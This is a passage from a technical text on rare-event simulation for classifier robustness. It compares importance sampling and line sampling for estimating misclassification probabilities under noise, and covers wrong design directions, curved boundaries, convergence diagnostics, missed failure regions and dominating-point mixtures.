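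| Angle θ | Importance sampling draws (= calls) | Lines | Line sampling calls, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 540 | 1 | 5 |
| 5° | 660 | 20 | 100 |
| 10° | 1,190 | 105 | 525 |
| 20° | 12,600 | 1,220 | 6,100 |
| 30° | 1.2 million | 14,200 | 71,000 |
| 45° | 4 × 10¹² | 450,000 | 2.2 million |

All entries are for 10% precision and exclude the search. Errors of 10 to 30 degrees are realistic for directions found without gradients, as the earlier example of averaged failing noise vectors showed.

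Line sampling's advantage in number of calls shrinks from a factor of about 100 to just over 2 within the first 10 degrees. It is smallest near 15 degrees, at 1.7, and then grows again. With bisection and m = 11, importance sampling needs slightly fewer calls than line sampling between about 10 and 20 degrees.

Importance sampling deteriorates much faster than line sampling at large angles. Beyond 36 degrees, it needs more draws than crude Monte Carlo. Line sampling's variance per line can't exceed crude Monte Carlo's variance per draw, so it never needs more lines than crude Monte Carlo needs draws for the same accuracy. With five calls per line, it needs more calls than crude Monte Carlo only beyond about 69 degrees.

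The rarer the misclassification, the more accurate the direction must be. At p = 10⁻¹², where β is 7.03, a direction that is off by 10 degrees multiplies R for importance sampling by 4.7, and one that is off by 30 degrees multiplies it by 15 million. For the less rare misclassifications, the factors are 2.0 and 1,900.

### Moving the centre back

When the direction is wrong, much of the increase in the number of draws importance sampling needs comes from keeping the centre on the boundary. If the direction is off by 30 degrees, the centre is 5.49 from the origin and well to the side of the real failures. Moving it back along the same direction to a distance of 3.38 cuts the number of draws from 1.2 million to 72,000, even though only 3% of those draws are errors. At 45 degrees, moving the centre back to 2.31 cuts the number from four trillion to 1.8 million.

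With the centre at its best distance, R grows roughly as

exp(β² sin²θ/(1 + sin²θ)),

which is also the growth rate for line sampling. The two methods then differ only by a moderate factor in samples, between 4 and 7 at angles from 20 to 45 degrees, which five calls per line largely cancel. Line sampling's robustness to a bad direction is therefore real, but it is an advantage over a badly placed centre more than over importance sampling as such.

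Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give a formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the failing noise and a Gaussian proposal whose direction, distance and width may all be wrong. When the width is fixed at that of the true noise, the divergence is smallest with the centre at the average component of the failing noise along the chosen direction. At 30 degrees this distance is 4.29, and the method needs about 121,000 draws. This distance is not quite the best for the variance, but is well short of the boundary. They also prove that the divergence grows without limit as β increases unless the angle shrinks to zero, whatever the distance and width.

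In practice, θ is unknown. When masked gradients or kinks make the gradient check at the crossing unreliable, a centre short of the boundary is safer than one on it.

### A curved boundary

Now let the direction be exact and the boundary curved as in the derivation of Breitung's formula, with height β + a and a = ½ Σ κᵢyᵢ². For small a, each line contributes about Φ(−β)e^(−βa), and the mean contains Breitung's factor ∏(1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2). Squaring the contribution doubles the exponent, so its mean square contains ∏(1 + 2βκᵢ)^(−1/2) instead. Dividing the mean square by the squared mean gives

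K = ∏ᵢ (1 + βκᵢ)/√(1 + 2βκᵢ).

For line sampling with an exact direction, R rises from 1 on a flat boundary to K. Importance sampling's R is also multiplied by K, so at β = 4.75 it rises from 6.4 to 6.4K. At a fixed sideways position, the mean square for importance sampling is exp(β²)Φ(−2β − a), which is close to exp(β²)Φ(−2β)e^(−2βa), and averaging over y gives the same product.

Twenty directions with βκ = 0.5 give K = 3.25. Importance sampling then needs about 2,000 draws, and line sampling needs 225 lines, or about 1,100 calls. The curvature also lowers p from 10⁻⁶ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, so crude Monte Carlo would need about six billion draws.

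| K | Importance sampling draws | Lines | Line sampling calls, m = 5 | Ratio of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 600 | 10 | 50 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 860 | 50 | 250 | 3.4 |
| 3.25 | 1,970 | 225 | 1,120 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6,290 | 900 | 4,500 | 1.4 |

As K grows, the ratio falls towards R/m, where R is the value for importance sampling with a flat boundary. For large β, this limit is β√(π/2)/m, or about 1.2 here. Line sampling removes the variance along α. This is nearly all the variance when the boundary is almost flat, but removing it reduces the variance only by a constant factor when the boundary is strongly curved. With m = 11, importance sampling needs less computation than line sampling once K exceeds about 2.2.

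Curvature towards the origin raises K more than curvature away from it. One direction with βκ = 0.5 multiplies K by only 1.06, while −0.4 multiplies it by 1.34 and −0.49 by 3.6. At −0.5 the formula gives an infinite mean square, although Breitung's formula for p remains finite down to −1. The true variance of line sampling is always finite, since no line can contribute more than 1, but K no longer indicates its size. A boundary that bends that sharply towards the origin passes close to a few unusual base points, and these dominate both averages.

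The approximation also requires few curved directions, because a has to be small on typical lines. The linear classifier with 784 equally weighted pixels and uniform noise doesn't meet this condition. Each βκ is only 0.015, and the formula gives K = 1.09, which implies about 430 draws or 9 lines. But the 783 small bends add up to a typical a of 1.7, half as large as β. Importance sampling actually needs about 3,200 draws, as found earlier, and a normal approximation suggests that line sampling needs roughly 200 lines, so both need far more than K predicts. Line sampling still needs only about a third as many calls as importance sampling.

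*Reliability Analysis In High Dimensions* addresses the corresponding problem for estimates of p itself. It reports that FORM and SORM can give incorrect results when there are many variables, and derives a version of the parabolic approximation for the limit of infinitely many variables.

### Why small samples usually give low estimates

Like crude Monte Carlo, both methods tend to underestimate p when a few rare samples account for much of the total. The 30-degree error shows how large the underestimate can be.

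With the centre on the boundary, it lies β tan θ = 2.74 standard deviations to one side of the design point. The draws that resemble real failures land about 2.74 standard deviations from the centre, back towards the design point. Draws beyond that distance contribute half of p, but only 0.3% of all draws land that far out, and half of those are not errors. A run of 540 draws, enough for 10% precision with the right direction, contains an average of 0.8 such errors. About 44% of runs contain none, and their estimates average half of p.

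Such a run looks normal because missing the large weights lowers both its estimate and its sample variance. Its estimated coefficient of variation would be around 50%, while the true value is 470%.

The proportion of errors among the draws also doesn't show whether there are enough draws. When the centre is on a flat boundary, half of the draws are errors at every angle θ, although 540 draws are enough at some angles and a million are too few at others. Beh and colleagues prove in general that the number of errors in the sample must grow for the estimate to converge, and that this may not be sufficient.

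Line sampling has the same weakness in a milder form. At 30 degrees, the median line meets the boundary at 5.49 and gives an estimate of only a fiftieth of p. About half of p comes from one line in 150, so roughly half of all 100-line runs include no such line. The coefficient of variation estimated from such a run would be roughly 40%, while the true value is 119%.

### How many samples the estimate needs before it settles

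A variance can be enormous because of samples so rare that nobody will ever see one. It is then a poor guide to the behaviour of a typical run. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, replace it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the average of ln(w/p) over the noise that really causes errors. Here w is the weight, so w/p measures how much rarer such a noise vector is under the proposal than among real failures. They show that the required number of draws is about

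exp(D).

Their theorem for rare events has two halves. If N = exp(D + t) for some positive t, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln(w/p) > D + t/2),

where the probability refers to real failing noise. If instead N = exp(D − t), the probability of an estimate of at least (1 − δ)p is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln(w/p) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Both bounds become small once t is several times the typical fluctuation of ln(w/p). The lower half shows that an estimate from far fewer samples than the threshold is almost certainly too low.

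For crude Monte Carlo, w is always 1, so exp(D) = 1/p. For the half-space at p = 10⁻⁶ with the centre on the boundary, D = 1.59 + ½β²tan²θ. The next table lists the resulting threshold alongside R.

| Method | exp(D) | R |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Importance sampling, 0° | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Importance sampling, 10° | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Importance sampling, 30° | 210 | 11,900 |
| Importance sampling, 45° | 400,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |

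The two criteria agree when the direction is good. At 30 degrees they differ by a factor of more than 50, but the threshold is then imprecise, because ln(w/p) fluctuates by about 2.9, which corresponds to a factor of about 18 in w/p. The estimate begins to approach p after a few hundred draws and usually reaches the right order of magnitude after a few thousand, but 10% precision takes 1.2 million. The theorem concerns the start of convergence, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds for practical use.

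The same theory applies to line sampling, because it is also a form of importance sampling. Each line's contribution divided by p equals the density of its base point among real failures divided by its density among all noise vectors, and these ratios have a known mean of 1. At 30 degrees, the threshold is about 22 lines, or 110 calls.

A binomial example in the paper shows how far the two criteria can differ. The proposal is the distribution of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same distribution for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The threshold based on the divergence is about 3,700 samples, while the second moment of the weights is 2.8 million.

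A numerical error in the preprint's example of a rare event makes importance sampling look impractical. The example gives the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 fair tosses as 0.68 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and the number of draws needed as about 10²⁸ even when sampling from a coin with a 90% chance of heads. This probability is too low, because 100 heads in a row, a less likely event, has a probability of 8 × 10⁻³¹. The correct probability is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the number of draws needed is on the order of exp(D), which is about 5.

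Beh and colleagues show that, as a sequence of problems becomes rarer or gains dimensions, the ratio of estimate to truth converges to 1 if and only if w/(pN), evaluated at a random failing noise vector, converges to zero. So N has to exceed w/p for practically all failures, not just the average one. At 30 degrees, roughly one real failure in six has w/p above 3,800, so a run of a few thousand draws can still miss a noticeable part of p.

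### A fitted Gaussian that settles early

Beh and colleagues apply their condition to the Gaussian that best fits the failing noise, which is narrow along u. For a half-space, this Gaussian's divergence D tends to ½ ln(2π/e), or 0.42, as p goes to zero. The estimate therefore converges as long as N grows, however slowly, while crude Monte Carlo needs N to grow faster than 1/p.

The variance, however, is infinite for this Gaussian. At β = 4.75 the weights have finite moments only up to order 1.04, barely above the order 1 needed for a finite mean. Beh and colleagues conjecture that once N is large enough for both methods to converge, crude Monte Carlo may converge faster.

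The shifted proposal N(c, I) is a compromise between the two. Its threshold exp(D) is 4.9 draws instead of about 1.5, and grows in proportion to β, but no failing draw in the half-space can have a weight above 12.4p. Five draws is still very few, and bounded weights make the error far easier to control.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size (2016)* makes the general point that the mean square error can be infinite while the average absolute error stays moderate. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, go further and propose to drop the variance as the criterion in some problems. They ask directly for

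P(|p̂ − p| > δp) ≤ ε

at a sample size that grows only moderately as the event becomes rarer. The usual route to such a statement is Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the left side by the squared coefficient of variation divided by δ². This bound is loose when draws with huge weights are so improbable that a realistic run contains none.

Their argument is sound if the unseen draws account for a negligible part of p. This condition holds for the fitted Gaussian, where those draws accounted for about 1% of p, but not at 30 degrees, where they account for half. A single run isn't enough to tell which case applies. Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to the variance rather than a replacement, and warn of the risk of underestimation.

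### What effective sample size shows

Many programs report an effective sample size, the equivalent number of equally weighted draws. With Yᵢ for the contribution of draw i, as before, it is

N_eff = (Σ Yᵢ)²/Σ Yᵢ².

N_eff is 100 if a hundred errors have equal weights, and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than all the others. For line sampling, the Yᵢ are the values Φ(−cᵢ).

As N grows, N_eff/N tends to 1/R. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling (2020)* describes the general connection between effective sample size and the χ² divergence, which is R − 1 for the failing noise. The paper also shows that the sample size must be large compared with the second moment of the weights to guarantee accuracy. For the exact design point and 540 draws, N_eff is about 85.

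The sum in N_eff must include only the weights of misclassified draws. The weights of all draws have a second moment of exp(β²), or 6.5 billion at β = 4.75, because a draw that falls far short of the boundary can have a huge weight even though it contributes nothing to the estimate. Computing N_eff from every weight would therefore give a value near 1 even for an excellent proposal.

The square of the estimated coefficient of variation is 1/N_eff − 1/N, so N_eff adds no information to it. A low N_eff proves that the estimate is unreliable, but a high one shows only that the sampled weights are well balanced. In the 30-degree example, runs that drew no large weights have a higher N_eff than runs that drew one. The estimates from the runs with a large weight may be closer to p or far above it.

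Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small estimated variance can't serve as a general test of convergence. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size depending only on ε at which the estimated variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for any target and proposal, provided that the function being averaged has a mean square of at most 1 under the target. Since some problems need arbitrarily many draws, the test must sometimes be passed before the estimate has converged. The guaranteed sample size is about 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, so the theorem is a proof of principle. In their binomial example, though, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws and gave a false impression of the actual error.

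They propose using the largest weight instead. Let Q be the largest Yᵢ divided by the sum of all Yᵢ, and let q be the average of Q over repeated runs, which lies between 0 and 1. They suggest accepting a sample size once q is below a threshold such as 0.01. Unlike the estimated variance, q is not an importance sampling estimate, so repeated runs estimate it reliably.

q, the largest weight's share of the total, works well when applied to the errors in the half-space. With the exact design point, the largest weight is close to its maximum of 12.4p and the total is about pN, so q is 0.023 at 540 draws and falls below 0.01 at about 1,240. With the design point off by 30 degrees, q is above 0.1 in most runs of 540 draws.

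The test can still pass before the estimate has converged. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct an example with N₀ equally likely points under the proposal, one of which carries just over half of the target's probability. Until the sample hits that point, all its weights are equal and q is small. They prove in general that a small q is necessary for convergence, but it is sufficient only under extra conditions. For a classifier, repeating the run with a different centre or direction is a useful extra check, because a run with the same proposal tends to miss the same points.

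### Guarantees for a finite sample

In *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, Bousquet (2024) reviews what evidence a safety authority could accept for a small failure probability. He considers asymptotic convergence too weak because it is hard to tell when the asymptotic regime has begun. He asks instead for a bound on the probability of a given error at the sample size actually used.

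Importance sampling can meet this demand if the whole failure region lies beyond the tangent plane at the design point. For the half-space, each draw contributes between 0 and 12.4p. Bernstein's inequality, which uses both this range and the variance, shows that the probability of an error above 30% is less than 5% with 540 draws. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives an upper bound of 11% on the same probability. Neither inequality requires the estimate to be Gaussian.

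The assumption about the failure region is the weak point because it is difficult to prove for a deep network. Replacing the theoretical limit with the largest weight observed in the run would bring back the original problem, since the weights that matter are the ones that were not observed.

Line sampling has a similar guarantee under the same condition. If every failure lies beyond the tangent plane and α is exact, no line contributes more than Φ(−β). The guarantee is strong when the boundary is nearly flat, because p is then close to Φ(−β), and it weakens as curvature makes p smaller.

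### Comparisons on structural problems

In *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004) conclude that methods which perform well in a few dimensions may become impractical in many, while some forms of Monte Carlo simulation can handle high dimensions. A benchmark project proposed the same year aimed to compare the accuracy and efficiency of the newer methods. *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems* describes the project's three test problems, which have many random variables and include linear and nonlinear structures.

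We can check the formula for a wrong direction on Papaioannou and Straub's problem with the oscillating score. The initial direction there was about 49 degrees from the final direction of an adaptive run of 150 lines. If we assume that the boundary is flat and the final direction is correct, the formula predicts the coefficient of variation of standard line sampling from only the failure probability, 5.29 × 10⁻⁴, and the angle.

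| Lines | Predicted with sin²θ | Measured over 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 150 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The agreement is surprisingly good for a rippled boundary, and some of it may be luck. With the printed correlation, 1 − cos θ, the prediction for 150 lines would be 0.42, half the measured value.

The measured values also fall more slowly than 1/√N. Going from 80 to 150 lines reduced the value from 1.02 to 0.84, whereas 1/√N scaling would have reduced it to 0.74. Independent lines with a fixed direction obey the 1/√N law exactly, so the discrepancy is probably due to the skewness of the estimates. Even 500 runs contain few of the very high estimates, so the standard deviation computed from those runs is uncertain and usually too low.

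The six-storey building with 244 random variables is the more favourable case. De Angelis and colleagues' 30 lines gave a coefficient of variation of 7.6% at p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to R = 1.17 per line. The boundary must have been nearly flat around a good direction. If the small remaining variance came from curvature, importance sampling would also have K = 1.17 and would need an estimated 880 draws for the same precision, about five times the 180 calls that line sampling used. Crude Monte Carlo would need 1.3 million draws.

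## Several failure regions, and regions that are missed

A classifier with ten classes can make nine different errors on the same image, and the noise that causes each error may lie in a different direction. The examples so far had one design point and mostly one failure region. With several regions, both estimators can miss a large part of p while the results look normal.

### Two regions on opposite sides of the origin

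Suppose a three-class classifier predicts one wrong class when u·x ≥ 4.75 and the other when u·x ≤ −4.80. The two half-spaces have probabilities 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.79 × 10⁻⁶, so p = 1.81 × 10⁻⁶. A search for the design point correctly returns c = 4.75u, and importance sampling then draws from N(c, I).

Under this proposal, u·X has mean 4.75 and variance 1. A draw lands in the second region only if u·X falls at least 9.55 standard deviations below its mean, which happens about once in 1.5 × 10²¹ draws. At 10,000 images a second, the average wait is about five billion years, so all the errors in a practical run lie in the first region. With 540 draws, the estimate is typically within 10% of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, which is 56% of p. The estimated coefficient of variation is about 10%.

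The estimator is still unbiased. A draw in the second region has an average weight of 1.2 × 10¹⁵, and multiplying this by the chance of such a draw gives exactly the missing 0.79 × 10⁻⁶. If one of the 540 draws landed there, the estimated probability would exceed a trillion. The average over all possible runs is right only because about one run in 3 × 10¹⁸ gives an estimate that is far too high, while nearly all the others give one that is too low. The true relative second moment is 9 × 10²⁰, compared with 550,000 for crude Monte Carlo.

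The usual diagnostics don't detect a missed failure region. The effective sample size is high, no single weight dominates, and repeated runs give similar estimates because they all miss the same region. Taking a hundred times as many draws doesn't fix this, although it does help with the skewed samples from a single region described in the previous section.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, analyse a standard Gaussian variable, with failure defined as a value above γ or below −kγ, for k between 0 and 3. They prove that when the proposal is centred on γ and the number of draws grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate concentrates around the probability of the upper tail alone. The sample's relative second moment stays moderate even though the true one grows exponentially. For k of 3 or more, they show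 that the missed tail is so improbable that even the true relative second moment does not grow exponentially.

Bai and colleagues also measured the effect on a ten-step random walk that fails if it strays too far in either direction. With step size 0.2 and 10,000 draws, a proposal centred on one of the two design points estimated the failure probability at 9.43 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of ±0.63 × 10⁻⁸. A proposal that covered both sides gave 1.93 × 10⁻⁷. Across six step sizes, the one-sided estimate was between 47 and 52% of the two-sided one.

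### Regions at other angles

Opposite failure regions are the worst case. The table shows how a proposal centred on the first design point samples the second region when both boundaries are flat and at distance 4.75.

| Angle between the design points | Share of draws beyond the second boundary | Relative second moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 26% | 700 |
| 60° | 0.9% | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 90° | 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
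| 180° | 10⁻²¹ | 8 × 10²⁰ |

A simple model suggests that 60 degrees is a natural angle between the directions towards two wrong classes. The model assumes that the gradients of the logits are all equally long and perpendicular to one another. The direction towards wrong class j is g_j − g_c, where g_j is the gradient of its logit and g_c is the gradient of the original class's logit. Two such directions share the term −g_c, so the cosine of the angle between them is ½. Real gradients are less regular, but the shared term tends to keep the directions towards different wrong classes from being opposite.

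At 60 degrees, some of the proposal's draws land in the second region, but most of these are far along u and have tiny weights. The noise vectors that make up most of the region's probability have a much smaller component along u. A run of 540 draws typically recovers less than 1% of the second region's probability, and a run of 10,000 recovers about 4%. With nine wrong classes at equal distances and 60 degrees apart, a 540-draw run with one centre would therefore give an estimate of about a ninth of p.

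### What line sampling misses

Line sampling misses the opposite failure region if it searches only along +α, as in the earlier OpenTURNS run. With α = u and a search in both directions, a single line gives p exactly.

Searching in both directions doesn't help with a region at right angles to α. If we add a third half-space, v·x ≥ 4.75, with v perpendicular to u, its boundary is parallel to α, so no line crosses it, and only one line in a million lies inside the region. A run of 100 lines will almost certainly give an estimate of 1.81 × 10⁻⁶, with zero estimated variance, although p is now 2.83 × 10⁻⁶.

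When the second region lies at 60 degrees to α, the lines cross its boundary, but typically at a distance c of 9.5, where Φ(−c) is 10⁻²¹. Estimating that region's probability to 10% would take several million lines.

Combination line sampling, which adds a second direction and averages the results, can still underestimate p. Suppose one set of lines finds regions one and two, and another set finds only region three. Their weighted average lies between two incomplete totals, so it is less than p, the total probability of all three regions.

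### Mixtures of proposals

The standard remedy for importance sampling is a mixture of proposals centred on several failure points c₁, …, c_r:

q(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; cₖ, I),

where the shares πₖ add up to 1. For each draw, the experimenter picks centre k with probability πₖ and adds standard Gaussian noise to it. The weight has to use the density of the whole mixture, not just that of the chosen component:

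w(x) = 1/Σₖ πₖ exp(cₖ·x − ‖cₖ‖²/2).

In the example with opposite regions, a mixture with equal shares has a relative second moment of 6.5, almost the same as for one half-space with an exact design point. About 550 draws are enough to estimate the whole of p with 10% precision. Covering the second region takes almost no extra draws if the experimenter knows where it is.

Equal shares are inefficient when most of the centres contribute little. If one of r regions contains nearly all of p, only one draw in r goes there, and the relative second moment is about r times as large. It is better to make πₖ proportional to the first-order estimate Φ(−‖cₖ‖). If the regions are well separated and these estimates are accurate, the relative second moment is then the average of the regions' separate values, about 6.4 at these distances, regardless of the number of regions. Keeping a minimum share for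 each centre protects against poor estimates.

Estimating the probability of each wrong label separately also works. Each misclassified image receives exactly one wrong label, so p is the sum of these probabilities. Importance sampling can use a different centre for each label and count only draws with that label. Line sampling can use a different α for each label and record only the parts of each line where the network predicts it. The sum is unbiased if each separate estimate is, but if one label has two distant failure regions, its estimate can still miss one of them.

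### Looking for more centres

A targeted attack searches for the nearest point at which a chosen wrong class overtakes the original one. In the reliability search described earlier, this means replacing s by f_j − f_c. With ten steps of two calls each, nine targeted searches take 180 calls, and 999 searches for ImageNet take about 20,000. Skipping the more distant classes saves calls but can miss much of the failure probability when there are many of them. A region at distance 5.75 has 0.4% of the probability of one at 4.75, but 998 separate regions at 5.75 would together have more than four times the probability of the one at 4.75.

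Restarting the search from random points may reveal several regions of the same class. Agreement among restarts is only moderate evidence that no others exist. If 5% of starting points lead to a certain region, 20 restarts miss it 36% of the time. The proportion of starting points that lead to a region is also a poor measure of the region's probability, because it depends on how the gradients guide the search.

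Increasing the noise, used earlier to check β, is also a good way to look for missing regions. In the opposite-regions example, doubling σ halves both distances. The first region alone would then produce 88 errors in 10,000 draws, but the two regions together produce 170. The labels of the errors show which class the proposal left out, and a targeted attack on that class can then be used to find the second centre.

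Adaptive methods such as Safe-ICE can discover several regions without gradients, but only if their early rounds come near them.

### A share of true noise

Drawing 10% of the samples from the true noise distribution caps every weight at 10. In the opposite-regions example, this reduces the relative second moment from 9 × 10²⁰ to about 2.4 million, and a single draw from the second region can no longer produce an estimate in the trillions.

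The estimate will almost certainly still be 56% of p, though. A run of 5,400 draws includes about 540 from the true noise, and the chance that any of them lands in the second region is 0.04%.

The true-noise draws can be used to bound the probability of unknown failure regions. By the earlier 3/N rule, ruling out an unknown region of probability 10⁻⁶ takes three million true-noise draws with no errors outside the known regions, even if the estimate itself needs only a few hundred draws.

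### Dominating points

Large-deviations theory gives a condition for a set of centres to be complete. In standard normal space, the points a₁, …, a_r are dominating points if they meet three requirements:

- Every failing x lies on or beyond the tangent plane of at least one of them, so that aᵢ·(x − aᵢ) ≥ 0 for some i.
- Each aᵢ is the failing point closest to the origin among those on or beyond its own plane.
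- Removing any of the points would leave some failing x uncovered.

The closest dominating point is the design point. If the whole failure region lies beyond its tangent plane, no others are necessary.

A single failure region needs several dominating points if its boundary bends towards the origin, because parts of the region then lie on the origin's side of the tangent plane at the first point. Arief and colleagues give the outside of a ball as an extreme case, a connected region with infinitely many dominating points. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so a finite set of dominating points is possible, though it may be very large.

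*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* finds the points one by one:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Find the failing x closest to the origin that satisfies aᵢ·(x − aᵢ) < 0 for every aᵢ on the list.
3. Add this x to the list and return to step 2. Stop when no failing x satisfies the conditions.

Each new condition excludes the half-space that the latest point covers, so the search can't return to it. The search finds the points in order of increasing distance from the origin.

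Step 2 needs an exact solver, because a gradient search could wrongly conclude that no failing point remains. The method expresses the network as a mixed-integer program. For a ReLU unit y = max(z, 0) whose input z lies between l and h, it introduces a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 and requires

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ hb, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

These conditions force y to equal z if b = 1 and to be zero if b = 0. All the constraints are linear, and the quantity to minimise, ‖x‖², is quadratic. The numbers of variables and constraints grow only linearly with the size of the network, but the solver may have to examine a huge number of on–off combinations, since forty units have about a trillion.

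The proposal is an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on the dominating points. If a failing x lies beyond the tangent plane of aᵢ, its weight is at most r exp(−‖aᵢ‖²/2), and hence at most r exp(−β²/2). The relative second moment is therefore at most

r exp(−β²/2)/p,

which is r times the earlier limit for a single tangent plane. From this bound the paper proves that, for Gaussian noise and any piecewise linear model, the relative second moment grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold rises, while p falls exponentially. The guarantee requires the complete list of points.

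In the paper's test on telescope data with ten input features, the search found 53 dominating points for a random forest and 217 for a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. With 50,000 draws, the estimates had narrow confidence intervals at every noise level. If p is near 10⁻⁶ and close to Φ(−β), the bound for 217 points is about 2,700, which corresponds to 270,000 draws for 10% precision. The number of draws needed is probably much lower, because draws from neighbouring centres cover some of the same failure regions.

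### A week of searching on a digit classifier

Bai and colleagues applied the search to an MNIST digit classifier. The network had only two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and about 95% test accuracy. They added Gaussian noise to all 784 pixels of one correctly classified image. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and they stopped there without knowing how many remained.

They then compared proposals with between 1 and 41 centres, using 100,000 draws for each, at noise levels σ from 0.1 to 0.2. The number of centres made no noticeable difference to the estimates, which agreed with crude Monte Carlo wherever it found enough errors to count. The confidence intervals tended to widen as the number of centres grew.

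Another experiment compared importance sampling runs of 10,000 draws each with a reference value estimated from ten billion crude Monte Carlo draws. The coverage in the table is the proportion of runs whose ordinary 95% interval contained the reference value.

| σ | Reference p | Share of p beyond the first tangent plane | Coverage, 1 centre | Coverage, 100 centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ | 81% | 94.9% | – |
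| 0.18 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 79% | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| 0.19 | 4.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 79% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.20 | 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 78% | 87.7% | 95.1% |

With one centre, the intervals were too optimistic at three of the four noise levels. The better figure at σ = 0.17 is less certain because the reference value has a margin of about 5%. With 100 centres, the intervals were about 14% wider at σ = 0.17 but 10% narrower at σ = 0.20, so the extra centres did little harm.

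This image is an easy case because the first dominating point accounts for about four fifths of p and the single-centre proposal also reaches the rest. At σ = 0.20, about 0.7% of the proposal's draws land in the additional region that the second point covers, which contains 11% of p. The average weight there is only nine times that of errors beyond the first plane, compared with almost 60 times in the 60-degree example above.

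The first boundary also seems nearly flat. If it were exactly flat, its probability of 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ at σ = 0.20 would imply 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ at σ = 0.17, and the measured value was 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Whether all the points are necessary

Bai and colleagues conclude that a good estimate does not always require all the dominating points. They prove that if one point is strictly closest to the origin, a proposal centred on it alone gives an estimate that approaches p as errors become rarer, provided the number of draws does not grow exponentially. If several points tie for closest, the mixture must include all of them. Using only one of them gives at best the right order of magnitude.

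A farther failure region becomes negligible as the noise shrinks, but sometimes only when p is extremely small. If one boundary is 1% farther from the image than another on the opposite side, the farther region's share of p drops below 10% only when p is around 10⁻⁴⁹. At p near 10⁻⁶, the second boundary must be about 9% farther away than the first for leaving out its region to lower the estimate by less than 10%. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example in which the boundaries lie at 4 and 4.04, and a run of 1,000 draws almost certainly underestimates p by about 46%. They recommend the usual variance criteria where finding all the points is feasible, and call for diagnostics that can detect such underestimation.

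Their explanation of the digit result has a gap. A failing point can make the variance of the single-centre proposal explode only if it lies in the ball of radius 2‖a₁‖ around −a₁, the mirror image of the design point. They checked numerically that practically no failing noise lies in this ball. But in 784 dimensions practically no noise lies there at all, because the radius is at most about 10 and typical noise is 28 from the centre. The check would therefore pass even if there were a failure region directly opposite the design point. The agreement with ten billion crude draws is much stronger evidence, but it covers only one image and one small network.

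### An upper bound from a learned failure set

Arief and colleagues designed Deep-PrAE (Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation) for systems whose internal workings are unknown, such as driving software in a simulator. It is meant to give an upper bound on p rather than an exact estimate, and the bound is meant to remain valid when the method's estimate of the failure region's shape is wrong.

The method assumes that failure is orthogonally monotone, meaning that if x fails, so does every point whose coordinates are all at least as large. If inputs are non-negative, the whole box between each safe sample and the origin is then also safe. The union of these boxes therefore contains no failures.

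1. Collect samples with any rare-event method and label them safe or failing.
2. Train a small ReLU network to separate the two groups.
3. Shift the network's decision threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the union of boxes. The set it labels failing then contains every true failure.
4. Find all the dominating points of this learned failure set by mixed-integer programming.
5. Estimate the probability of the learned set by importance sampling with a mixture centred on those points.

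The learned set contains the true one, so its probability is at least p. The final estimate can still fall slightly below p through sampling error. A poorly trained network loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. Step 5 checks the draws against the learned set, so it needs no further runs of the original system.

The union of boxes could serve directly as the learned set, but its jagged boundary has many unnecessary dominating points. In a two-dimensional test, the union had 64 dominating points, while the trained network needed only two. At the rarest setting, the relative error was more than 500% with the boxes and about 40% with the network. The upper bound from the boxes was also up to a hundred times higher.

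The same test included probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the two dominating points and underestimated p by about 50%. Its reported relative error was still below 5% at most settings, so the reported error did not reveal the missed point. A splitting method, which approaches the failure region in stages, gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two Gaussians performed well.

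Deep-PrAE's bound is of little use for image noise. The monotonicity assumption is doubtful, because a misclassified image need not stay misclassified when every pixel changes further in the same direction. Even if the assumption held, the upper bound would be close to 1, because practically all random noise would lie outside the boxes. The chance that one noise vector is smaller in magnitude than another in all 784 coordinates is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

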